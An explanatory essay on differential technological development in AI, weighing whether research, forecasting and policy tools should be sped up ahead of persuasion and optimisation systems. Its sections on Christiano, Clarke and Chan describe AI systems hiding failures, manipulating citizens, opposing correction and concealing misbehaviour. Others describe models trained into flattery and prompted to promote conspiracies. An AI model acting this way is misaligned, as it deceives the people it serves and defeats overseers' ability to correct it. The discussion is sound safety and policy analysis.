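# Differential technological development in AI: should tools for research, forecasting and policy be built ahead of tools for persuasion and optimisation?

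## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it, or slowing the dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the policy in *Existential Risks* (2002) and applied it to whole fields such as nanotechnology and biotechnology. Several researchers have since asked whether the same reasoning holds within a single field, artificial intelligence. If it does, developers and funders should speed up AI systems that help people find out what is true and plan well, so that these arrive before systems that persuade people or optimise for a measurable target.

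During an election, one AI system might help a voter decide whom to support by asking what she cares about, comparing the candidates' records with her answers and pointing out where the evidence is thin. Another might try to win her support for a particular candidate by choosing the message most likely to persuade her and adapting the next one to her reply. Both systems may use the same facts, and both may change her vote, but their measures of success differ. The campaign's system succeeds if she backs the candidate, and the campaign can get an early indication within minutes by asking her. The advisory system succeeds if she makes the choice she would have made with good information and plenty of time, though nobody may ever learn whether she did.

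The adviser is an epistemic tool, meaning an AI system intended to help people reach true beliefs or sound plans. Research assistants, forecasters and policy analysts are also epistemic tools. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do, whether or not the belief is true or the action serves them. A persuasive message can be accurate, but its accuracy is not the reason for sending it. Optimisation here means improving a measurable result that gives quick feedback, such as clicks, sales or a test score, which is narrower than the term's technical meaning.

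### Why the order of arrival matters

Bostrom started from the weakness of bans. If a technology has large commercial potential, he wrote, people will probably develop it, because the world contains many independent powers and fairly little surveillance. A ban is especially hard to enforce if the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a destructive machine that copies itself in the open environment. He argued that people can still influence how fast technologies develop and potentially the order in which they appear.

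In 2002 he defined the policy as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up the implementation of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In nanotechnology, this meant putting defences in place before many independent powers had offensive capabilities, since a technology that many parties share is extremely hard to contain. In biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. He considered an advance that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless it was made by a country that "we identify as responsible".

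Bostrom restated the idea as a formal principle in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machine intelligence far beyond the human level, and again in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The principle is to slow the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin), and to speed up the development of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce that risk. The later wording uses "development" where the 2002 wording used "implementation". This difference matters somewhat in practice for AI, because a company can finish building a capability and still hold back its release.

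In the 2019 paper, Bostrom also gave his clearest reason for caring about order, which is that timing matters even if every technology people can develop will eventually arrive. Ideally the protective technology comes before the destructive one. If it doesn't, Bostrom wanted the unprotected period between them kept short, so that other countermeasures, or luck, could get people through it. For example, if a disaster has a 5% chance of striking in each unprotected year, the chance of avoiding one is about 60% over ten years and about 86% over three. Bostrom added that timing also determines what kind of society receives an invention, so delay helps if societies are getting better at handling dangerous ones.

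The philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg argues in the chapter *Differential Technology Development* that if vaccines had come before long-range sea voyages, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that European contact brought to the New World. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come later.

Bostrom noted that the principle alone offers no solution where protection stays much harder to build than the destructive technology, or where attack keeps the advantage even once both are mature. It also requires some foresight. His 2019 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody could choose a sensible order if the colours were completely unpredictable, so Bostrom supposed that the balls differ in texture and that texture gives a clue to colour. He also imagined elastic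 bands between some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls others along. In AI, this second complication is called spillover, meaning the extent to which work on a helpful capability also speeds up dangerous ones, or AI in general.

In his 2002 founding text on differential technological development, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, despite its own dangers, because it would help against so many other threats. One of his reasons was that a superintelligence "could advise us on policy". He therefore treated machine advice as a protective capability, but one that would arrive together with everything else a superintelligence could do. The newer proposal is to separate the advisory capability from the others and develop it first.

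### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Bostrom's principle gives a funder a goal but little guidance on how to pick projects. Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg, most of them then at the University of Oxford, tried to supply that guidance in *Differential technology development* (2022). They propose looking across a whole portfolio of technologies for cases in which one lowers the risk of another, and then trying to change their relative timing. They use low-emission energy as a precedent.

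In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues classify technologies by how they affect a risk. A risk-increasing technology does harm insidiously or could cause a catastrophe. A safety technology reduces the harm by modifying the risky technology. A defensive technology reduces the risk without modifying that technology. A substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk.

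Sandberg's examples of safety technologies include permissive action links, the locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. These locks also show the problems with adding safety late. Military commanders resented them, installation lagged for years, and according to one account the codes may have been a row of zeros. Sandberg names seat belts and airbags as defensive technologies, although they could equally be described as modifications to the car. Encryption that can withstand a quantum computer is a clearer example, because it leaves the quantum computer unchanged. His examples of substitutes include the chemicals that replaced ozone-depleting substances.

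The same categories apply to the voter's example. If a developer trains a campaign's chatbot to make no false claims, the chatbot contains a safety technology. A program that checks the chatbot's claims for her is a defensive technology. If she ignores the chatbot and takes her questions to an independent adviser, the adviser is a substitute. One epistemic tool can evidently fill more than one of these roles, depending on what the voter would have used without it.

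The framework depends on someone being able to anticipate a technology's impacts, or at least identify them once they appear, and on someone being able to change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable".

People sometimes fail to foresee how a technology will be used. Sandberg recalls Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors told him that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and drew on it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as the destructive power of nuclear weapons follows from the energy in nuclear reactions. It is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Language models have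 improved in small steps, and Sandberg considers it very foreseeable that larger ones would enable new kinds of scam and disinformation, because earlier language software already showed signs of this. When foresight fails, acting late may still help. Sandbrink and colleagues say in their forum summary that the approach can be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

Sandberg finds that bans tend to hold when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight and have strong reasons to do so. He also draws on work on the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that twenty laboratories each decide independently whether to build something harmful, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one builds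 it is about 64%, and it approaches certainty as more laboratories join. The same arithmetic favours protective technologies, because the work still happens if one funder pays for it, even when most fail to see its value. This is part of why Sandberg puts more hope in speeding up helpful technologies than in holding back harmful ones.

The framework has since changed its name but kept its two conditions. The October 2022 working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), had the subtitle "A responsible innovation principle for navigating technology risks". The December 2023 revision changed "principle" to "consideration", and its abstract describes the approach as one lens for generating options that then need wider scrutiny. *Science and Public Policy* published the article in 2024 (volume 51, issue 6) as Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

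### Terms from machine learning

Applying the framework within AI takes some knowledge of how AI systems acquire their abilities. Developers train a model with a training signal, which is information that scores the model's outputs so that the training procedure can make high-scoring outputs more likely. Large language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This signal is immediate and takes almost no effort to obtain, because the document already contains the right continuation. Developers then train the model further with other signals, such as people's ratings or automatic tests of whether the model's programs run correctly.

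Training raises the average of $r$, the score that an output receives. People want a higher $v$, the output's real value to the person who asked, but they can seldom measure $v$ directly. They use $r$ as a proxy, a measurable stand-in that can rise without $v$ improving. The voter's adviser, for example, might learn from the ratings that voters give at the end of a conversation. Voters will often give a high rating to an answer that is clear and friendly but wrong, and training on those ratings would produce more such answers.

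Feedback delay is the time between a system's output and a reliable signal of whether the output was good. It may be seconds for an advertisement and decades for advice about a pension reform. The delay limits how often a developer can correct a system and test the correction. A developer who waits a day for results can do this 365 times a year, while one who waits a year can do it only once. Developers can partly get around this by scoring thousands of forecasts at once, or by testing a model on past events whose outcomes were not in its training data.

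A question is hard to check when its right answer arrives late, takes a lot of work to establish or is disputed. "Which candidate would serve this voter best?" is hard to check in all three ways. Sandberg, following the policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, holds that technological fixes tend to work when people can judge their effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Epistemic tools often don't meet this condition, especially on political questions.

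Developers can reward different parts of an AI system's work during training, as an election forecast illustrates. Under outcome-based training, the developer rewards the system for its final result, without judging how the system reached it. If the system gives a 70% probability that turnout will exceed 60%, the developer can compute the forecast's Brier score after the election. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if turnout exceeded 60% and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if turnout exceeded 60%, and 0.49 if it did not.

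Process-based training judges the steps of the reasoning instead of the final result. For an election forecast, a reviewer checks whether the system looked up turnout in comparable elections, read the polls correctly and did its sums right. The reviewer can do this before anyone votes, so feedback takes only as long as the review. But the method depends on the reviewer's judgement. If a wrong step can look sound to the reviewer, the reviewer's approval is itself only a proxy for correct reasoning.

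The last idea is dual use, which means that the same technology can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Most leading AI systems are general-purpose models, which a company trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks through further training, written instructions or access to tools such as a search engine. The voter's adviser and the campaign's chatbot may run on the same model with different instructions. Much of what makes the adviser good, such as understanding the voter's concerns and explaining a policy clearly, also makes the chatbot good. Dual use makes the framework's first condition harder to meet, since Sandberg expects differential development to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. It also means that a model's abilities alone do not determine how much it helps anybody, so researchers measure uplift, which is how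 much better people perform with AI help than a comparison group does without it.

### How the idea reached AI

The practice is much older than the term. Sandberg finds a possible first case in the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare so that attacking a city would no longer be worthwhile. The term dates to Bostrom's 2002 paper, as Nielsen (2024) notes, and *Superintelligence* brought it to a wider readership in 2014. Until then, the discussion mostly treated AI as one technology among several and asked whether it should arrive before or after the others. Within AI, people worried about safety wanted safety methods to advance faster than capabilities in general.

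The more specific question of which AI capabilities should come first has a shorter history. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote about machine learning that serves easily measured goals better than other goals. Beth Barnes, also an alignment researcher, wrote about the risks of AI persuasion in 2021. In 2022 Ought, a non-profit that built the research assistant Elicit, argued for supervising AI systems' reasoning process. In 2024 the researcher Lukas Finnveden examined which kinds of AI work on epistemics, meaning how people form beliefs, deserve priority. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published work in 2025 and 2026 on which AI applications to accelerate.

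## The argument for changing the order, and the objections to it

The case for building epistemic tools first comes in pieces from several of these writers. Assembled, it has five steps:

1. Machine learning improves fastest on tasks that give quick and cheap feedback.
2. Persuading people and holding their attention give feedback of that kind, while long-range forecasting, policy and planning do not.
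3. If nobody intervenes, AI will therefore become good at persuasion and optimisation before it becomes good at helping people judge and plan.
4. That order is a bad one, because people need good judgement to handle whatever AI brings next.
5. Developers and funders can change the order.

Someone could accept that persuasion tools have a head start and still see no useful response, either because people will cope with them or because nobody can do much about when each kind of tool is built.

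### Why quick feedback favours persuasion

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him figure out whether he should. A persuader can try many strategies and keep the ones that work. They can also build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour, then search for actions that lead him to vote for her. These methods suit any goal that people can measure easily over a short time. They don't suit helping Bob decide, because the right choice depends on whether Alice's election would help create the kind of society he wants. Christiano argues that trial and error can't solve this problem, and that the adviser has to understand why advice would lead to a good outcome, even to learn from new data.

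Christiano lists five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them figure out what is true |
| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Improving their reported life satisfaction | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

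In each row, the goal on the left is a proxy for the one on the right. People already find the proxies easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search through far more actions than they could consider themselves.

Barnes described the same gap from the developer's side. A developer who wants a persuasive model can hire people to rate its outputs and ask them whether it persuaded them. A developer who wants a model that explains things correctly needs specialists to check each explanation, which makes the training much harder to scale up. Barnes added that a persuasive model can start by imitating skilled human persuaders, and that the attitude a person expresses during a conversation is a good early sign of success. She considered training a model to persuade much easier than training one to act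 in the world over days to years, even if the developer scores persuasion by what people believe several days later. Developers can also make a model more persuasive without intending to, because customers' ratings reward telling people what they want to hear.

The gap is probably widest in philosophy. Labellers can say whether an argument convinced them as easily in philosophy as in any other field, but there is little agreement on what makes a philosophical argument correct, so hiring specialists doesn't solve the problem.

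*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, turns the first step of the argument into a general rule. Under his "verifier's law", the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI on that task, because anyone who can check solutions can also set up reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a score. Wei calls the two "proportional", but the word is loose here, since verifiability has no agreed scale. The amount of feedback matters as well as its speed. Statisticians can measure a country's GDP every year, but that yields a few hundred figures at most, far too few for methods that work on millions of examples. An AI system for macroeconomic advice could therefore lag behind even if everyone agreed on how to score it.

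Ought sorted tasks by how long people must wait for the outcome. Its long-horizon tasks include forecasting over years and decades (the long-term consequences of vaccines, for example), policy and governance, planning by individuals and institutions, and research on AI alignment. Its short-horizon tasks include keeping people engaged with videos and posts, developing physical technologies such as new toxic molecules, persuading people in short conversations, and predicting consequences 30 minutes ahead. Ought judged that gathering outcome data for the long-horizon tasks is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". It asked only for parity, not a lead, wanting AI to help people figure out what is true and make plans *as much as* it helps them persuade and optimise.

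Forecasting is on both of Ought's lists, so the lists don't neatly separate epistemic tools from other tools. A system that predicts next week's events can be scored next week, so it should improve fairly quickly. Persuasion, meanwhile, can be slow to measure. In Barnes's most optimistic scenario, training for lasting changes of opinion goes badly because the data are hard to get and nobody has a strong incentive to achieve results over years. The argument is therefore strongest when comparing persuasion in short conversations with advice about the distant future, and applies much less to a comparison between a fact-checker and a decade-long propaganda campaign.

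### Why a bad order might be hard to correct later

Anyone who argues that the order matters has to explain why the damage from building persuasion tools first would last. If tools that give good advice followed a few years later, people might put up with the damage until then.

Barnes thought there was probably a point of no return. Once very persuasive systems are common, the people who control them can take over any attempt to check whether AI systems are truthful and use it for their own purposes. If people have already adopted truthful assistants, those assistants can filter out the manipulation. The outcome would then depend on which technology people came to trust first. Barnes guessed that the danger from persuasive AI was perhaps ten times smaller than the danger from powerful systems pursuing goals that nobody intended, though she expected the two to overlap.

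Christiano describes a slower process, in which people build proxies for what they care about and have AI systems pursue them. A police force, for instance, might use AI to reduce complaints and increase the public's reported sense of security. Eventually the systems do this by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. For a while people notice such problems and improve the proxies. As the arrangement becomes more complex, repairing it also becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people do that by trial and error too, which again serves some easily measured target. People therefore also lose the ability to notice and fix the problem.

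Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, suggests five reasons why people might not switch such systems off. Anyone who stops using them while others continue falls behind on profits, budgets or re-election. People who benefit from the systems lobby against rules. For some time most people are better off, so they can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. Society may become unable to function without the systems. Finally, the systems may oppose attempts to fix the problem. Clarke compares the situation with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because the others had them, and trade with the British made people better off at first, but the British eventually turned to manipulation, confiscation and conflict. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, found the comparison apt and thought that dependence on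 the systems and opposition from them were the most important of the five reasons.

Forethought gives a more general reason in an essay on how AI affects people's understanding of the world. People with good information and good reasoning tools find it easier than people with bad ones to recognise what would improve their reasoning further. Forethought offers the Scientific Revolution as an example of good reasoning leading to better reasoning, and cults as an example of the opposite, since they often make members move into shared housing and cut off friends who ask questions. AI adds new feedback loops. Developers train later models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so errors can carry over. Early systems also shape what users expect, and therefore what kinds of system companies can sell.

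Other forces counteract both improvement and decline in a society's understanding. Sustaining either takes people's effort, and deceivers eventually run short of willing helpers. People also adapt, for instance by distrusting a source that has misled them. Forethought expects AI to weaken both forces, because automated labour is cheap and people may adapt too slowly. But it also describes a scenario in which people adapt successfully and a bad start corrects itself. People tire of a polarised internet and start using browser tools that trace where a claim came from and highlight manipulative wording. Politicians respond with subtler language, but faking a claim's origin remains hard, so the public is still much better off.

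These historical examples show that such loops can occur, but not how often, because Forethought chose cases in which the loop kept going. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, Finnveden (2024) sees "very solid grounds" for thinking that AI's influence on people's beliefs is important, but only "decent plausibility arguments" for thinking that an early lead, good or bad, will persist. The need for a particular order depends mostly on the second, weaker claim.

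Some epistemic tools could help against a specific danger even without a lasting loop. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI forecasting could help defenders by predicting when and how malicious actors might attack. If forecasting is easier to automate than weapons expertise, automating AI research would leave defenders better off at any given level of danger. If it is harder, the danger would arrive before the forecasting tools that could help against it. Chan and colleagues leave open which is true.

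### How developers and funders could change the order

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that small speed-ups to epistemic tools can be enough when AI is advancing rapidly, because AI capabilities then change considerably within a few months. If a dangerous capability is due in May and its safeguard in July, bringing the safeguard forward by three months reverses their order.

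Forethought names four ways to speed up chosen AI applications. The first is to supply better data and better tests. For example, a dataset of known errors in decision-making could help developers build AI that helps people avoid serious mistakes, and a benchmark could score the work of automated negotiators. A good test directly addresses the problem of slow feedback, because it gives developers a target and can also provide a training signal. The second way is to build scaffolding, the software around a model that breaks up its work and connects it to tools. The third is to persuade AI companies and governments to devote computing power to the chosen applications, which will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. The fourth is to remove obstacles outside the AI, by improving an interface, building a trusted brand or preparing an institution to adopt a tool quickly.

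Better tests have limits. Wei notes that preparation sometimes makes answers easier to check, but still not trivial to check. For example, a list of famous Dutch footballers would help check whether a person is a Dutch footballer, but it would leave out many players. Answers to policy questions are much harder to check, because nobody can list them in advance.

Ought proposed process-based training as a way to avoid waiting for outcomes. The method breaks a long task into short steps that each make sense separately, so that people can demonstrate and judge each one. Asked whether iron supplements would help a particular person, the system would clarify what she hopes to gain, search for studies, check whether each is a controlled trial on people like her, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. Experiments have since tested this approach, but Ought recognised from the beginning that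 developers can almost always raise a given score by training the whole system on the final result. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way had already replaced more structured ones, so an early lead for process-based tools might not last. Ought's answer was that people will probably want process-based systems once outcome-based ones cause trouble, and will be able to switch only if someone has already worked out how to build them.

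### A worked example of timing

The value of a speed-up depends on how much it also speeds up the danger. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that without intervention a danger arrives in month 12 and its safeguard in month 20, leaving an unprotected period of 8 months. The danger might be a system that holds persuasive conversations with millions of voters, and the safeguard a tool that helps voters check what they hear. A programme brings the safeguard forward by *d* = 5 months, to month 15, but some of its work also helps the people building the persuasive system. With spillover of *s* = 0.2, each month gained for the safeguard brings the danger forward by 0.2 months, so the danger arrives one month earlier, in month 11. The unprotected period falls to 4 months.

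In general, the unprotected period shrinks by *d*(1 − *s*), so it gets shorter whenever *s* is below 1. This is not enough to make the programme worthwhile, because an earlier danger has costs of its own. Let *h* be the harm per unprotected month and *p* the share of that harm that the safeguard prevents once it arrives. Let *c* be the cost per month of everything arriving sooner, which leaves institutions less time to prepare. The earlier safeguard prevents harm of *phd*. The earlier danger adds harm of *hsd*, and the loss of preparation time adds *csd*. The net gain is

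$$G = d\,[\,ph - s(h + c)\,]$$

which is positive when

$$s < \frac{ph}{h + c}$$

If *h* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, losing a month of preparation is half as bad as living through an unprotected month. If the safeguard works perfectly (*p* = 1), the programme has a net benefit as long as spillover is below 1/1.5, or about 0.67. With *s* = 0.2, the gain is 5 × (1 − 0.3) = 3.5, equivalent to avoiding three and a half unprotected months. If the safeguard prevents only half the harm (*p* = 0.5), the limit on spillover falls to about 0.33, and the gain with *s* = 0.2 falls to 5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 1.

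A programme can shorten the unprotected period and still do harm. If *s* were 0.8, the danger would arrive in month 8 and the safeguard in month 15, so the period would shrink from 8 months to 7. Even with a perfect safeguard, the gain would be 5 × (1 − 1.2) = −1.

The formula holds only while an unprotected period remains. With *s* = 0.2, a speed-up of 10 months brings both arrivals to month 10. Moving the safeguard further forward would prevent no more harm, but the spillover would keep bringing everything else closer. The example also treats arrival as the moment when people start using the safeguard, so a tool that voters ignore for a year after its release counts as arriving a year late.

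### Would the tools arrive anyway?

One objection is that companies may build epistemic tools without outside help, because people pay for good advice. Forethought accepts much of this. It finds it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades, and thinks the gain may be only weeks or months for applications that are fashionable or obviously profitable. But it argues that markets take time to work, and that the money and talent still flowing into AI suggest investors haven't yet taken all the good opportunities. A funder might gain many months, or even years, on applications that few customers would pay for, that are hard to imagine in advance or that are blocked for some other reason.

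A subtler version of the worry is that a funder who pays for a tool may only displace a company that would have built the same thing. In the worked example, if four months of the programme's five-month speed-up would have happened anyway, its real speed-up is one month and its gain falls from 3.5 to 0.7. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought answers that companies may take a year or two to adjust, and that the temporary lead may come at a critical time. It also advises funders to choose tools that companies have little market incentive to build.

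Another reason not to rely on the market is that buyers struggle to judge these tools. Forethought points out elsewhere that it is hard to say what counts as good in many areas of reasoning, so people may trust a tool far too much or too little. A mediocre adviser that reached the market early could keep its customers because they are used to trusting it. Competition might then produce many products that look like epistemic tools and sell well, without making them accurate. The objection from markets is therefore strong for tools whose results users can check, such as a coding assistant or a short-range forecaster, but weak for advice on policy.

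A related objection is that better models will make today's work obsolete, as deep learning did with earlier translation software. Forethought recommends aiming at near-term benefits, which are easier to predict, and preferring things that survive a change of model, such as high-quality datasets, over scaffolding that fits only one model. Even scaffolding that lasts for one generation of models could be worth building if that generation coincides with a critical period.

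Progress in models can also make work on tools more valuable. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes two bottlenecks, the quality of the underlying models and the effort people put into building tools on them. Two years earlier, the models were the main bottleneck. Now many useful tools could probably work with existing models, so the bottleneck is more often effort. But AI can do a growing share of this work, so the same tools will take less human effort to build later. Forethought admits that waiting is sometimes better. The choice depends on whether the tool would still arrive before people need it, and a tool that guards against a fast-approaching danger may not.

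### Would faster tools leave less time to prepare?

People who think AI is already advancing too quickly have reason to dislike any programme that speeds up part of it. Better research tools may also help AI researchers. If AI as a whole then advances faster, there is less time to write laws, test systems and learn how to control them.

Forethought's answer depends on the kind of tool. Automated negotiation, for example, contributes little to core AI progress. It could shorten the time available by adding to the excitement and attracting investment, or lengthen it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and the net effect is probably very small. Tools that automate research are different, because progress in automating one field can carry over to another. For those, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would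 be if nobody built it. This comparison is qualitative and doesn't estimate the spillover.

The answer in the worked example depends heavily on *c*, which measures how bad it is to lose a month of preparation compared with having an unprotected month. Someone who considers the loss four times as bad would set *c* at 4. Even with a perfect safeguard, the limit on spillover would then be 1/5, and a programme with *s* = 0.2 would only break even. Two people can therefore agree about everything a tool does and still disagree about whether to build it. They may also disagree about *s*, which depends on how far anyone can separate helpful capabilities from harmful ones.

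Chan and colleagues raise two further concerns. Safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Automation would then favour the more measurable work within AI research, as Christiano predicts for society at large. Human institutions may also fail to speed up. It already takes years to understand a new technology's effects and respond to them, and faster progress could lead to hasty decisions such as unenforceable bans. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that faster progress could also draw political attention to the problem, and that better forecasting could help people adapt.

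### Are measurable goals really the problem?

People chased easily measured targets long before machine learning, and the world has survived. In the late 1940s George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which efficiently finds the best solution to a large class of mathematical problems, and he later tried using it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. In the end he followed a common-sense diet. Sceptics take this as the normal pattern, in which people apply a new method too widely, notice the silly results and stop. But Dantzig could check the plan before he ate anything. The danger is greater when a system acts on its own and its mistakes are less obvious.

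Clarke makes a similar point about institutions, arguing that human ones are open enough for people to discover tampering, while current AI systems are hard to interpret. For example, New York's police used a system of crime statistics called CompStat, and people who tampered with the figures to meet its targets were eventually caught. Shah disagreed in part because he considers a machine-learning system easier to inspect than a human brain. Replacing individual employees with AI should therefore not make an institution more opaque, though replacing the whole institution with one system probably would. Shah also questioned Clarke's example of American police departments that use biased algorithms to predict crime, because the alternative is biased human officers and possibly more crime. Clarke granted the point but replied that using such algorithms now could entrench them before they become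 more powerful.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, disputed the claim that pursuing measurable goals leads to disaster. He noted that Google's search engine is optimised for measurable targets and still gives people far better access to information than they had before. He also doubted that the pressure on institutions is as strong as Christiano suggests. Politicians routinely ignore economists' advice on raising GDP, even though GDP is about as measurable as a goal can be. A company that pursues only revenue growth is also more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for lasting growth.

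Ngo's most important objection is that an AI system capable of pushing a measurable target to a catastrophic extreme while people try to stop it should also be able to pursue a vague goal, much as people can follow vague instructions in an unfamiliar job. To reach that extreme, the system would have to reason about many things that are hard to measure. Developers could train it on many short tasks with quick feedback and then give it long ones. If its skills carry over, slow feedback is no longer much of a handicap for epistemic tools, and the default order may not be so bad.

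Christiano agreed that skills may carry over, and in reply to Ngo he listed several ways a system trained on 100-day tasks might handle a 10,000-day one. For instance, it might gather money and influence for most of that time, then use the methods it learned on the shorter tasks. But the system would bring along its goals as well as its skills. If its training rewarded it for persuading people, it might become good at persuading them over decades. Christiano called it a wide-open empirical question whether systems can generalise from short tasks to long ones, but argued that this wouldn't imply they can generalise from goals that people can measure to goals that they can't. Ngo later added a note that he had misread part of Christiano's argument as a claim about narrow AI systems under competitive pressure, and no longer fully endorsed that section of his critique.

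The exchange narrows the disagreement largely to whether the intended goals carry over along with the skills. If both do, persuasion tools will lose the lead that quick feedback gives them as models improve. If only the skills carry over, the systems will be able to plan far ahead without becoming trustworthy advisers, and someone will have to build trustworthy ones deliberately.

### Speeding up helpful tools or slowing dangerous ones

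A funder could also improve the order by delaying dangerous technologies, but Forethought thinks that speeding up safeguards is usually better. Many people are trying to advance powerful technologies, and delay often has drawbacks, so trying to slow that work tends to create opponents. Almost everyone can support a tool that helps people, even if it isn't their own priority. Speeding up is also easier, as Sandberg argued too, because one team can do it alone, while a team that gives up profitable but dangerous work may leave it to a competitor. Forethought still wants some effort to go into slowing down, but considers it less promising and less neglected.

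These arguments are about what people can achieve and don't settle which change would do more good. With the invented numbers above, delaying the danger by one month, with everything else unchanged, prevents one unit of harm. Bringing the safeguard forward by a month prevents only 0.7 units if the safeguard works perfectly and 0.2 if it prevents half the harm. Delay has no spillover and doesn't depend on the quality of the safeguard. But delaying a dual-use technology also delays its benefits, which the example leaves out.

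Delay also gives time to institutions that AI tools can't easily speed up. A government with a better forecast may know in advance that workers will lose their jobs, but the workers still need time to retrain. Chan and colleagues worry about this sort of mismatch.

Forethought's reasoning about timing makes modest delays look more useful than Forethought suggests. If a few months can change which of two capabilities arrives first, a delay of a few months can do so too, even if a competitor eventually fills the gap. Some delays also need no agreement between companies. Barnes suggested that the large AI laboratories could try not to advance persuasive applications or get people excited about them. A laboratory well ahead in persuasion could do this alone, delaying the capability by however long its rivals need to catch up.

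## How to tell helpful capabilities from harmful ones

A programme to speed up safeguards needs a way to tell them from dangerous capabilities. This is hard in AI because the same model may run both a chatbot that advises voters and one that a campaign uses to persuade them. Finnveden compares capabilities in pairs. He considers how good AI is at forecasting, for example, relative to more dangerous work, rather than whether forecasting is safe in itself. He proposes three such comparisons, but they give little indication of what happens when opponents, or everyone else, can use the same tool, so two further tests are useful.

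### Persuading people of true things

Finnveden first contrasts AI's ability to persuade people of true things with its ability to persuade them of anything. If a system can talk people out of false beliefs but seldom into them, its persuasive skill is mostly helpful. If it does both equally well, its effect depends on who instructs it.

Researchers can measure this by choosing claims whose truth they know, deciding at random which side the AI argues, and recording how far people's beliefs move. Let *T* be the average movement towards the truth when the AI argues for a true claim, and *F* the average movement away from it when the AI argues for a false one. If a share *q* of all persuasive conversations promote true claims, the average conversation moves people towards the truth by

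$$qT - (1-q)F$$

which is positive when

$$q > \frac{F}{T+F}$$

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points out of 100 when told to promote them and lowered it by about 13 when told to debunk them. On those figures, at least 48% of conversations would have to debunk conspiracy theories for belief in them to fall overall. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by under 5 points and lowered it by about 11, which reduces the threshold to 29%.

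One weakness of the test is that nobody knows *q*. Another is that researchers can only run it on claims they can check, while people most need help with claims that nobody can check yet. The result can also depend on the format. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true claims had an advantage over false ones in conversations but not in bare hints.

A persuader can also mislead people without saying anything false, for example by listing only the opposing candidate's failures. Finnveden suggests testing what people know about related topics after they talk to an AI. If their answers get systematically worse, the AI may be misleading them. He also suggests having independent evaluators check whether an AI system contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences.

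### Understanding the world and building technology

The second contrast is between AI that helps people understand and predict the world and AI that helps them build new technologies. Finnveden puts forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy in the first group, and coding, AI research, biological research and robotics in the second. He suspects, without being confident, that the first group should come first. New technologies can cause accidents or reach the wrong people, and he worries most about AI systems seizing control and about biological weapons. Better understanding could reduce both risks.

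This is only useful if someone can speed up understanding without speeding up building by the same amount. Finnveden gives four reasons to think the two need different methods:

1. Builders usually get better feedback from the world. An engineer can load a model bridge until it breaks, while a diplomat can't run the same negotiation twice.
2. Builders can more easily make precise mathematical models, and these models help them more.
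3. Technology divides into specialities. Someone can improve a battery without knowing who will buy it, but predicting how a trade dispute will end takes some economics, law and history, and some knowledge of the people involved.
4. Technology is usually less political, so people who want to understand the world have to work harder to correct for political bias.

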